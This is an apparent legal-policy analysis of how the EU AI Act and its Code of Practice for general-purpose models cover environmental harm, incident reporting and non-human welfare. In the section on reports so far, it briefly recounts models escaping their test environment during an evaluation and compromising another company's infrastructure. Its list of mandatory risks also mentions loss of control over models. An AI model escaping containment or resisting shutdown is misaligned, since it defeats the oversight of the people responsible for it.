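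The phrase "specific to" is also ambiguous. Read strictly, it covers only risks that weaker models could not cause, but read more loosely, it also covers risks that frontier capabilities make substantially worse. The difference matters for the environment because much of the damage AI might do to nature, such as recommending too much fertiliser, doesn't require a frontier model and could come from quite simple software.

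The reference to the EU market suits a law based on the Treaty's internal-market article, but it is an awkward test for harm to nature. Read literally, the definition covers negative effects on health or society only if they lead to a significant impact on the market. The collapse of a commercial fishery would meet that condition, but the death of every fish in a valley that nobody uses would not, nor would a loss in the deep ocean that never affected European trade. A court might read the reference more broadly, as requiring only that the risk be large enough to matter across the EU. Article 55 supports this reading a little, since it refers to systemic risks "at Union level". Even on that reading, damage confined to one river would be unlikely to qualify.

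Because of the word "or", a model's reach alone might produce the necessary market impact. If so, a risk could be systemic without affecting any of the five listed interests, and an environmental harm from a model on hundreds of millions of phones could qualify without anyone having to show that the list covers nature. The Code of Practice does not take this approach, because its procedure starts from the five interests.

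A risk spreads across the value chain when one fault reaches many products. If forty companies build farming advice products on a model that misjudges how much nitrogen crops need, all forty may give the same bad advice. A control system that empties one chemical tank into a river poses this kind of risk only if many other plants rely on the same model.

The Act's definition of systemic risk sets no numerical threshold for harm. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. It sets no minimum for either and doesn't require that the harm be to people. The threshold of 10^25 operations in Article 51 helps determine which models are classed as having systemic risk, not how large a risk must be. Environmental damage can therefore qualify without a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, which a law that defines catastrophe by casualties and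 dollars might require. But providers and the AI Office must judge what is "significant" with little guidance from the text.

The definition of systemic risk also does not mention the environment. This omission stands out because the same article's definition of a serious incident does mention it.

### How environmental harm could still count

One argument relies on Ebert and Herbrich's broad reading of "fundamental rights", under which effects on the environment can make a risk systemic. The main obstacle to this reading is again the definition of a serious incident, which lists fundamental rights and the environment separately.

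A narrower version of the argument relies on rights that people undoubtedly have. In *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights held that Spain had violated a woman's right to respect for her home and her private and family life by failing to protect her from a waste-treatment plant's fumes. The Charter contains the same right. A model that made such serious pollution more likely could therefore threaten fundamental rights. But the pollution would count only because it affected people in their homes, so this argument would not protect a river that no one lives near.

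"Society as a whole" looks more promising, because it is the broadest phrase in the definition and societies depend on forests, soils and fisheries. But a society consists of people, every other item on the list concerns human beings or their institutions, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. On that reading, an ecological loss counts only if it is large enough to disrupt human life. The March 2025 draft of the Code nevertheless placed the environment under this heading, and the Commission accepted the final Code as adequate. The AI Office is therefore unlikely to reject outright the argument that the phrase covers environmental harm, though only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

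The least controversial argument is based on public health and safety. Poison in a reservoir threatens everyone who drinks from it, and calling that a risk to health requires no theory about the Charter. But severity then depends on how many people fall ill. Poison that killed every fish in the reservoir would pose only a small risk to health if the water company closed the intake in time.

All three arguments can bring large environmental harms within the definition of systemic risk, but the protection this gives the environment is mostly indirect. Damage to nature would count without an effect on people only under Ebert and Herbrich's wide reading of fundamental rights, and it would still have to meet the condition about the EU market.

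Recital 110 also leaves the environment out of its examples, which include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, threats to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It adds dangers that international work on AI has identified, such as help with making weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the capacity to control physical systems. Its only indication of scale is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

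The recital still helps the environmental case because its list of risks is explicitly open-ended and includes "major accidents", an established term in EU law. The Seveso Directive defines a major accident as one that leads to serious danger to human health or the environment. The AI Act does not refer to that definition, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that the legislators knew it. On that reading, a model that made large chemical spills more likely would pose the kind of risk the recital describes, even if the spills killed only wildlife.

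The recital also supports the looser reading of "specific". It mentions bias and false content, which much weaker models can produce, and it describes systemic risks as increasing with capability and reach. But a recital cannot override the conditions in Article 3(65).

### How signatories identify systemic risks

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, begins by repeating the aims of Article 1(1), including environmental protection. It then sets out a four-stage process for applying the definition of systemic risk. A signatory identifies the systemic risks from its model, analyses each of them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it reduces them and starts again.

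ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes this as a process providers carry out for each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. The Code requires signatories to complete the full process only before they put a model on the market, and again when they have grounds to think their earlier justification has seriously weakened. During development, they can use lighter tests at points they choose.

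Measure 2.1, which governs identification, combines an open search with a fixed list. The search has three steps:

1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. It works from five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the five interests in Article 3(65).
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on that list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks from its model.

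Appendix 1.1 also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list. These include the environment and, separately, "non-human welfare", as well as major accidents, critical infrastructure, privacy, public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. Signatories must also consider what they know about similar models, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel.

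For the second step, Appendix 1.2.1 names three essential characteristics, taken from Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. The Code also lists contributing characteristics, such as speed, irreversibility and a tendency to trigger other risks. Many ecological harms are irreversible, extinction most clearly. But because irreversibility is only a contributing characteristic, an irreversible risk that lacks an essential characteristic probably does not count as systemic.

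The Code's arrangement of these lists also supports the strict reading of "specific". A risk that increases with a model's capabilities has only a contributing characteristic. Being "specific" is an essential characteristic, so it must require something more, or the two entries would largely repeat each other.

Two of the possible sources of risk are also relevant to nature. One is the vulnerability of the setting that a model might affect, and "ecological environment" is given as an example of such a setting. This would let a signatory treat the same capability as more dangerous where an ecosystem is fragile. The other is "lawlessness", a model's tendency to act without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in its position would have. An AI agent that ran a factory in breach of its pollution permit would be a clear example. These entries help a signatory to analyse a risk,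 but they do not by themselves make environmental harm a systemic risk.

The fixed list is in Appendix 1.4. Every signatory must treat four risks as identified, whatever its own search finds:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
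- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The four listed risks do not include environmental harm. Some environmental disasters would fall under one of the four, such as a chemical attack on a reservoir, but a signatory does not have to examine what such an attack would do to wildlife.

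### Where an environmental risk can drop out

A company can exclude an environmental risk at the first step. Signatories must draw on the environment as an example, but the Code sets no minimum depth for considering it. A company that considers it briefly and concludes that its model could pose no systemic risk there has arguably met the requirement.

A risk on the list must also have the essential characteristics of a systemic risk. The table shows the results of applying these characteristics strictly to several environmental harms. These results are judgements, and a provider or the AI Office could reach different ones.

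| Possible harm | Specific to high-impact capabilities? | Significant impact on the EU market? | Able to spread across the value chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and running the model use large amounts of energy and water | Probably not, because the harm comes from the computing and not from what the model can do | Possibly, through energy prices | Yes, as use grows |
| Farming advisers built on the model recommend too much fertiliser | Probably not, because simpler software can make the same mistake | Possibly, through fisheries and drinking water | Yes, if many products use the model |
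| Shopping assistants persuade millions of people to buy slightly more | Only if frontier models persuade much better than others | Yes | Yes |
| The model helps someone design a toxin that kills pollinating insects | Yes, if weaker models could not help | Yes, through lost crops | Probably, if the model is widely available |
| The model helps poachers find the last population of a rare fish | Possibly | No | Probably not |

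The toxin fits the criteria for systemic risk best, partly because it resembles the weapons risks on the fixed list and partly because European farmers would lose money. The extinction of the rare fish fits them worst, although an ecocentrist would regard it as one of the gravest harms in the table. The everyday harms in the second and third rows fit the criteria for market impact and spread well, but fail or nearly fail the one for capability.

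Under the looser reading of "specific", a risk would qualify whenever frontier capabilities made it substantially worse. The risks from the shopping assistants would then be much more likely to qualify. Those from a frontier model acting as an autonomous farm manager might also qualify, because the model could make decisions that a farmer would once have checked, across thousands of hectares.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell why a signatory dropped an environmental risk from its assessment. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice requires each signatory to send the AI Office a Model Report describing how it searched for risks of the five types, but it does not explicitly require a reason for every risk the signatory rejected. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can demand more information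 under the Act, so it could reconstruct the decision if it were determined to.

### The dispute over compulsory and optional risks

The split between the four fixed risks and all the others emerged during the drafting of the Code. The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk, and signatories would have based their assessments on its taxonomy. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) separated "selected systemic risks" from "additional risks for consideration". Critics objected that Article 3(65) contains no such hierarchy.

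The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had the same compulsory list of four risks as the final Code. It moved the others to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", which gave the environment as an example of a risk to society as a whole. A signatory had to consider one of these only if the risk was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities and the signatory could reasonably foresee the model posing it.

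That month, several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the work in Parliament; Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council; and negotiators from four political groups. They objected that the draft had made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which the negotiators had never intended. They also argued that a code of practice could not narrow a law this way, because under EU case law only the legislature can set essential rules.

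Their legal argument was that the drafters had confused which models belong in the systemic-risk class with which risks providers must assess. Capability helps determine whether a model belongs in the class, but once it does, on their reading, its provider must assess every kind of systemic risk it may pose. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to examine a broad range of risks because of their size.

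The wording of Article 3(65) counts against the negotiators' argument, because it applies the capability condition to the risk itself. Recital 110 is more favourable, since several of its examples do not depend on frontier capabilities. The negotiators' objection to the word "voluntary" is stronger, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without dividing them into compulsory and optional ones. If an environmental risk meets the definition of systemic risk, a provider must assess and mitigate it whether or not it appears in Appendix 1.4.

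The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil society group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the capability condition would exclude many fundamental-rights risks, because those risks do not arise from a model's advantage over its rivals. A joint letter published by CDT (2025) added that, as a result, outside evaluators would examine only the risks that providers had chosen, and providers could refuse to give companies building on their models any information about the rest. Both points apply at least as strongly to the environment, which has fewer organised defenders in AI policy than privacy or equality.

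The negotiators who protested mentioned environmental protection only when they quoted the Act's aims. Their argument was about rights and democracy.

The drafters explained in the third draft that they had limited the compulsory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the definition of systemic risk requires. They regarded some of the omitted risks as serious, but thought other laws dealt with them better. They also did not want to fix too small a set of risks and methods while the science remained so uncertain, and saw the optional types of risk as a way to let the Code expand.

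Limited resources are another argument for focusing on fewer risks. The Code requires demanding tests for each identified risk, but good tests exist for some dangers and hardly at all for others. A team that must produce a formal evaluation for fifteen broad topics may do all of them badly. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting groups wrote that they had assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They saw risks specific to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk. Concentrating effort seems sensible for weapons and loss of control, where a single failure could do enormous harm.

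The argument that other laws already cover these risks is weaker for the environment than for the rights at the centre of the dispute. The drafters named the Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. None of these is an environmental law, and the EU's environmental laws mostly bind the operators of plants and data centres, not model developers.

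The final Code is a compromise that keeps the four compulsory risks but replaces the loosely worded optional appendix with a mandatory search for other risks. Considering the environment was previously optional, but signatories must now do so as part of that search. This is an improvement, although signatories still decide which risks the search identifies.

### What a provider must do after identifying a risk

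If a provider identifies an environmental risk as systemic, most of the duties that apply to the four specified risks apply to it too. Suppose a provider concludes that its model could help someone design a toxin that kills pollinating insects. Under the Code, the provider must develop scenarios for how this could happen and gather relevant information, for example by reviewing research and interviewing ecologists. It must then test the model, including with open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected abilities, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

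Evaluators must try to draw out the model's full abilities, using at least as much skill as a likely misuser would have. The Code describes 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must take part unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or the provider has searched properly and found no one suitable.

Before the assessment, the provider must set criteria for an acceptable level of risk. These must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do for the four specified risks, but the provider may use other criteria for an environmental risk if tiers are unsuitable. Either way, it must allow a margin for errors in its tests and for later improvements in the model.

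A signatory may proceed only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. For the toxin, it might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give full access only to vetted researchers. It must also protect the model against theft, monitor it after release, and report serious incidents, including environmental ones.

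The provider must explain its decision in the Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The provider must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions. A company that has not signed the Code can choose other methods, but it must still meet the duties in Article 55.

The Code sets no threshold for unacceptable ecological damage. One of its examples of a risk estimate expresses harm in euros, which would give more weight to crops than to wild insects, but providers may also use qualitative estimates. A company could therefore classify the loss of a wild bee species as severe even if no farmer lost income. It could also judge the same loss acceptable if it justified its criteria to the AI Office.

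## Serious harm to the environment as a reportable incident

The duty to assess systemic risk leaves environmental harm to interpretation, but the AI Act's rules on reporting mention it by name. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in "any" of four harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
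- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

Any one of the four harms is enough to make an incident reportable. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) infers this from the word "any", and also infers that the harms have no order of severity. A company may therefore have to report the poisoning of a river even if nobody fell ill or lost money. This is the clearest case of direct protection in the Act, because the harm counts even if no person lost anything.

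### Two duties to report

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a report as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider must also investigate and take corrective action, and the authority has seven days from the notification to take its own measures.

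If an incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that enforce those rights. The Act has no similar rule for environment agencies, so the officials who know most about environmental harm might not hear about a report of it.

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, and it defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models. For companies that sign the Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 provides both a list of harms and reporting deadlines.

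| Harm | High-risk AI systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

Serious environmental harm has the same 15-day reporting limit as serious harm to health or property and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Under the Code, as Samwald and colleagues set it out, a signatory updates its first report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has issued a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*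 (2025).

The reporting duty is broader than the duty to prevent harm because Measure 9.3 does not require the harm to come from a systemic risk. If farming advice tools built on a model recommended far too much fertiliser and the run-off killed the life in a lake, the risk would probably not count as systemic under Article 3(65), but the provider might still have to report the harm. It would then have to consider the incident the next time it searched for systemic risks, so a report could eventually lead to prevention.

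### When environmental harm is serious

The Act does not say how bad environmental harm must be before it is "serious". DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the undefined and vague terms in the definition. The Commission tried to clarify them in *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which it released for consultation in September 2025. The draft covers only high-risk systems, but the Code uses the same words about the environment, so the AI Office would have little reason to read them differently for models.

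For the meaning of environmental harm, the Commission turned to two existing laws. The Environmental Liability Directive covers harm to protected species and habitats, water and land. The Environmental Crime Directive of 2024 requires member states to punish serious offences against the environment. Its gravest class, "qualified" offences, involves widespread damage that is irreversible or long-lasting, for instance to a significant ecosystem or to the quality of air, soil or water. The Commission also took from that directive four factors for judging how serious the damage is:

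1. the baseline condition of the affected environment;
2. whether the damage is short-term, medium-term or long-lasting;
3. its extent;
4. whether it is reversible.

The draft gives two more examples, contamination of environmental resources and disruption of natural ecosystems, and leaves a blank for others. None of the four factors depends on how many people used the damaged place. But a footnote elsewhere in the draft says that judgements of seriousness should generally consider monetary value, which would make damage to a commercial fishery count as more serious than damage to a stream that nobody fishes.

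The Commission did not explain which of the two directives sets the threshold. A spill that wiped out a river's fish for three years would probably be environmental damage under the liability directive, but it might not be widespread or lasting enough for a qualified offence. The liability directive's lower threshold suits Article 73 better, because the first aim the Commission gives for the article is an early warning system, and reporting only damage on the scale of a grave crime would not provide early warning.

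The test for property is more concrete. Damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission also lists cultural significance, effects on people's livelihoods, permanence and further damage to the surroundings. A provider can often apply the main property test with a repair bill. The environmental test requires an ecologist and knowledge of the site's condition before the accident. The provider must also judge whether the environmental damage will last, which may be impossible within 15 days. Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report, and a cautious provider would send one.

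One passage of the draft treats environmental protection as a shared human interest. A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law that harms the "collective interests of individuals" across several member states, and the Commission gives environmental protection as an example of such an interest. A serious incident that is also a widespread infringement must be reported to the authorities within two days instead of 15. Pollution that crossed several borders could qualify, but only as harm to a shared human interest, which the ordinary 15-day duty does not require.

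The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidance. Article 73(7), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*, required guidance by 2 August 2025, so even the draft was late. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026. That month, Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) listed new Commission guidelines on high-risk classification, general-purpose AI and transparency among the main developments, but none on serious incidents. Spain's AI supervisor has published its own guide to reporting, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* summarises.

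### What the two directives mean for animals

The Environmental Liability Directive defines damage more narrowly than the Commission's one-line summary does, and it sets a different condition for each of its three types. Damage to species and habitats counts if it significantly affects their "favourable conservation status", roughly whether a species can sustain itself in the long term over its natural range. Water damage counts if it significantly worsens the water's ecological, chemical or quantitative status. Neither condition depends on harm to people, but land damage counts only if contamination creates a significant risk to human health. A chemical that killed every earthworm in a field but threatened nobody's health would not cause land damage under the directive.

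"Protected species" are mainly those listed in the EU's Birds and Habitats Directives, along with regularly occurring migratory birds and any species a member state chooses to add. Many familiar animals are not on the lists, including the western European hedgehog, which robotic lawnmowers sometimes injure. Unlisted animals can still count indirectly as part of a habitat or as a sign of the condition of water. Under the EU's water legislation, the ecological status of a river depends partly on the number, kinds and ages of its fish, so the loss of ordinary fish can amount to water damage.

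Annex I of the liability directive sets criteria for judging whether damage to a species is significant. Authorities consider the number of individuals, their density, the rarity of the species, and its capacity to reproduce and recover. They may disregard losses smaller than the population's normal fluctuations and damage from which the species will soon recover without help.

Suppose a faulty AI system on a survey vessel emits sound that deafens forty harbour porpoises, a protected species. In the central Baltic, where only about 500 remain, the injuries could threaten the population and would probably be significant. In the North Sea, which has several hundred thousand, the same injuries probably would not be. The porpoises would suffer equally in both places, but the directive does not count their suffering. An ecocentrist could accept this difference in treatment, but a sentientist would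 find it arbitrary.

The Environmental Crime Directive protects animals slightly more broadly than the draft guidance suggests. The Commission summarised only the directive's qualified offences. Several of the basic offences, such as unlawfully discharging pollutants, also apply where the conduct causes or is likely to cause substantial damage to "animals or plants", whether or not the species is protected. The four factors come from the rules on what makes damage substantial. If the final guidance referred to the basic offences, a provider could less easily dismiss the death of many unprotected animals. The factors would still concern the condition of the environment, not pain. The directive's offence of killing protected wildlife also exempts negligible numbers of specimens, so it gives little protection to a single animal.

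Farmed animals are not part of the natural environment in either directive, so under Article 3(49) they count at most as their owner's property. If an AI system shut off the ventilation in a barn and 30,000 chickens suffocated, the harm to property would be serious. If the ventilation instead ran too low for a week and ammonia burned the birds' eyes, but they still reached slaughter weight, the farmer could still use them for their intended purpose. Under the draft's test, that harm would probably not be serious. Harm to a stray dog would not count at all, because the dog is neither property nor wildlife.

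### Harms that the duty misses

Article 73 requires a report only after harm has occurred, so a provider that discovers a fault just before the fault empties a chemical tank has no serious incident to report. The Code goes slightly further by requiring signatories to include relevant patterns in their reports, such as data on near misses, but only once a serious incident has occurred.

The definition also requires an incident or malfunction, which the Commission describes as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. An AI system that finds oil as its owner intended has not malfunctioned, regardless of the emissions from burning the oil. A data centre's ordinary energy use is not an incident either.

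The draft also requires causation, meaning that the harm would not have occurred, or would probably not have occurred, without the incident. Indirect causes count, and the Commission gives the example of a system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. By the same reasoning, a farming system that misread a soil sample could be an indirect cause of pollution even though a farmer spread the fertiliser. But if 300 farms use five different systems and each farm adds a little nitrogen to the same river, perhaps no single system would pass the test, because the fish would have died without that system's contribution.

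Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes one system and one event, although some of the most serious risks come from AI systems interacting with each other. They cite simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a clean water supply, and their interactions depleted the resource faster until the whole system collapsed. They want the guidance to recognise that such interactions can produce unexpected behaviour. This change would help with cases like the fishery, but the 300 farms would remain difficult because their systems need not interact.

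Article 73 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the criteria for that class mostly concern people. Even within the class, the environmental ground does not apply to many of the systems most likely to harm nature. Under Article 73(9), providers of systems listed in Annex III have to report only incidents involving fundamental rights if other EU laws already impose "equivalent" reporting obligations on them. In the draft, the Commission applies this exception to all listed systems that help run road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, because two laws on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity already require reports in those sectors.

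Those two laws deal mainly with interruptions to essential services. For example, an AI system at a waterworks might add far too much chlorine to a tank and discharge the water into a stream, killing everything in it, while households' taps run normally. On the Commission's reading, Article 73 would not require the system's provider to report the harm to the stream, and the other two laws might not require anyone to report it either.

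The Commission's reading seems broader than the text of Article 73(9). The exception is for *providers* subject to equivalent obligations, but the infrastructure laws mainly bind the waterworks, not the company that sold it the software. A duty that does not cover environmental harm is also hardly equivalent to the reporting duty in Article 73, which does. The Commission could correct both points in the final guidance.

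The reporting rules for AI in products have similar gaps. Providers of AI in medical devices report only fundamental-rights incidents. AI in cars, aircraft and ships' equipment is outside Article 73 because separate safety laws cover those products. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into this second group. According to the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect Article 73, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The EU's Machinery Regulation already protects domestic animals and the environment in some circumstances, so the Commission would have grounds for keeping environmental harm as a reason to report, but the amendments do not specifically require it to do so.

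The environmental ground is therefore likely to matter for few high-risk systems. The remaining uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants and scoring credit, rarely affect the environment. Among products, the most plausible cases are pressure equipment, gas appliances and equipment for explosive atmospheres.

Reporting also depends on someone noticing the harm. Injured people and property owners complain, but dead fish in a remote valley may go unseen, and the 15 days begin only when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell third parties about any direct reporting channels. An ecologist who traced a die-off to a model's advice could use such a channel.

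### When the Article 73 duty begins

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the 2026 amendments delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which start to apply in December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products. Until then, no system is legally high-risk, so providers have nothing to report under Article 73. The law firm Pinsent Masons also counted incident reporting among the postponed rules when it wrote about the provisional deal on the delay.

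Many older systems will be exempt from the duty even after those dates. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. According to a recital in the amendments, a company can keep selling new units of the same unchanged model without meeting the new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that began selling an AI controller for pressure equipment in 2027 could therefore still be producing it years later with no duty to report a spill.

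The duty on general-purpose models has no such delay. Recital 115 (ai-act-law.eu) also extends it to incidents caused by a model's development, not only its use.

### Reports so far

The best-known report to the AI Office concerned cybersecurity. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), which argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

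No incident report filed for serious harm to the environment appears to be public. This is only weak evidence that AI has caused no such harm, because providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to report incidents and the AI Office handles model providers' reports under confidentiality rules.

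## Non-human welfare in the EU Code of Practice

The rules on serious incidents cover animals only as wildlife or as someone's property. The phrase "non-human welfare" in the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) could cover them as individuals. The Code lists it separately from "the environment" among the examples of risks that signatories draw on when they search for systemic risks.

### Why welfare is separate from the environment

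Welfare refers to the condition of individuals that can feel. A hen's welfare is poor if she is in pain, frightened or ill, whatever the state of her species. Environmental law protects species, habitats and natural resources, so it leaves out the billions of chickens that European farms raise each year.

Environmental protection and non-human welfare can conflict. North American grey squirrels, first released in the Italian region of Piedmont in 1948, displace native red squirrels and strip bark from trees. In 1997 Italian wildlife authorities began a trial eradication in a park at Racconigi to protect the environment. Animal-rights groups, which saw each squirrel's death as a harm, took the officials to court, and the work stopped. An appeal court acquitted the officials in 2000, but by then the squirrels had spread too far for eradication to be practical.

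EU law now mostly supports the authorities' position. The 2014 regulation on invasive species requires member states to eradicate a listed species if they detect it early, and the grey squirrel is on the list. Member states must spare the animals avoidable pain, distress and suffering. The decision to kill the squirrels therefore depends on environmental reasons, and welfare affects only the choice of method.

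Suppose a wildlife agency asks an AI model to plan the cheapest effective cull. A developer assessing only environmental risk would count the model's help as a benefit, but one that also considered non-human welfare would have to ask how many animals would suffer and how badly.

### How the phrase got into the Code

Animals appeared in EU policy on AI before the AI Act. In December 2018 the Commission's expert group published draft ethics guidelines that included "the environment and animals" in the principle of doing no harm. The final guidelines of April 2019 dropped that wording and referred to "all living beings" instead, but their checklist for developers still included a question about risk to the environment or animals.

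The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not mention animals. Its closest reference is to biodiversity, in recital 4 and the sandbox rules of Article 59.

The phrase "non-human welfare" first appeared in the European Commission's second draft of the Code, which listed it with the environment as a single item. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reproduces the list from the third draft, where the two are separate items.

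| Version | Wording | What signatories had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "environmental resources", with no mention of animals | They "may" identify further risks of this kind |
| Second draft, December 2024 | "the environment and non-human welfare" | Consider it when looking for additional systemic risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | "risk to the environment; risk to non-human welfare" | Nothing compulsory, as the whole list was "for potential consideration" |
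| Final Code, July 2025 | "the environment, non-human welfare" | Draw upon it when compiling the list of possible systemic risks |

Animal advocates had campaigned for the clause, coordinating during the consultations through Hive, an online community for people who work on animal welfare. The group included the campaign organisation Anima International, the philosopher Adrià Moret and Arturs Kanepajs, who later helped build a test of how AI models treat animals. They argued that legislators had neglected animals in the AI Act and that the Code was a chance to correct this. Over eight months they filed submissions and attended working-group meetings. Moret's website lists his contribution to getting the clause included.

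The phrase appeared within weeks of the first consultation, which fits the advocates' account. But the drafters did not mention it when they explained their changes to that part of the second draft. The European Commission counts more than 1,600 written submissions over three rounds, so it is hard to tell how much influence this group's submissions had.

### What legal force the phrase has

The Code is formally linked to the AI Act, although some advocates have said it is not. Article 56 of the Act provides for the Code, and EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, explains that the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, must ensure that it covers at least the obligations on general-purpose models. The Code's objectives tie it to Articles 53 and 55. A signatory that ignored non-human welfare when looking for risks would depart from the method it chose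 for showing that it complies with the Act.

According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the Code neither creates obligations nor extends those in the Act. It therefore cannot add animals to the definition of systemic risk. The Code's reference to non-human welfare has legal effect only if a risk to animals can already be systemic under Article 3(65) of the Act.

The drafters present non-human welfare as an example of a risk that falls under one of the five protected interests, and the third draft placed it under "society as a whole". A court would probably hold that "society" means only people, in which case cruelty to animals would count only if it distressed people or made them more callous. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka take a wider view in *Zoopolis* (2011), where they argue that domesticated animals are members of our communities and should have a kind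 of citizenship. A court is unlikely to go that far on the basis of one phrase in a voluntary code.

A risk to animals must also meet the other conditions in that definition. Suppose thousands of poultry farms adopt a management tool built on a frontier model, and the tool calculates that lame birds cost less than the extra space needed to prevent lameness. The effect could easily spread across the value chain and change the price of chicken throughout the EU. But simpler software could make the same calculation, so the risk might fail the capability condition, as bad fertiliser advice probably does.

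### Animals only, or AI systems as well

The Harder Problem Action Fund, a group that lobbies on AI consciousness, points out that no one has defined "non-human welfare" operationally. A working definition would have to specify which beings count, what harms them and how a developer could measure the harm. The Code's glossary has no entry for the term. When the meaning of the risk lists is in doubt, signatories must interpret them in good faith in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk, but neither definition specifies who must be harmed.

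The narrowest plausible reading of "non-human welfare" covers only animals. Animal advocates sought the phrase, it first appeared alongside a mention of the environment, and the EU treaties already recognise animals as sentient. The EU directive on animals in scientific research protects vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, but not insects or crabs. A developer that adopted the same boundary would at least know which animals to consider.

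A wider reading of "non-human welfare" includes AI systems, if any of them can suffer. The drafters used a term that excludes only humans instead of "animal welfare", the usual phrase in EU law. The Harder Problem Action Fund treats the phrase as an opening for AI welfare. Whether or not present systems are sentient, it wants rules that can take account of new evidence, because scientists may need decades to agree about machine consciousness. The research group CaML has also built a benchmark, *MORU*, that measures whether a model's compassion extends to digital minds and aliens as well as to vulnerable people.

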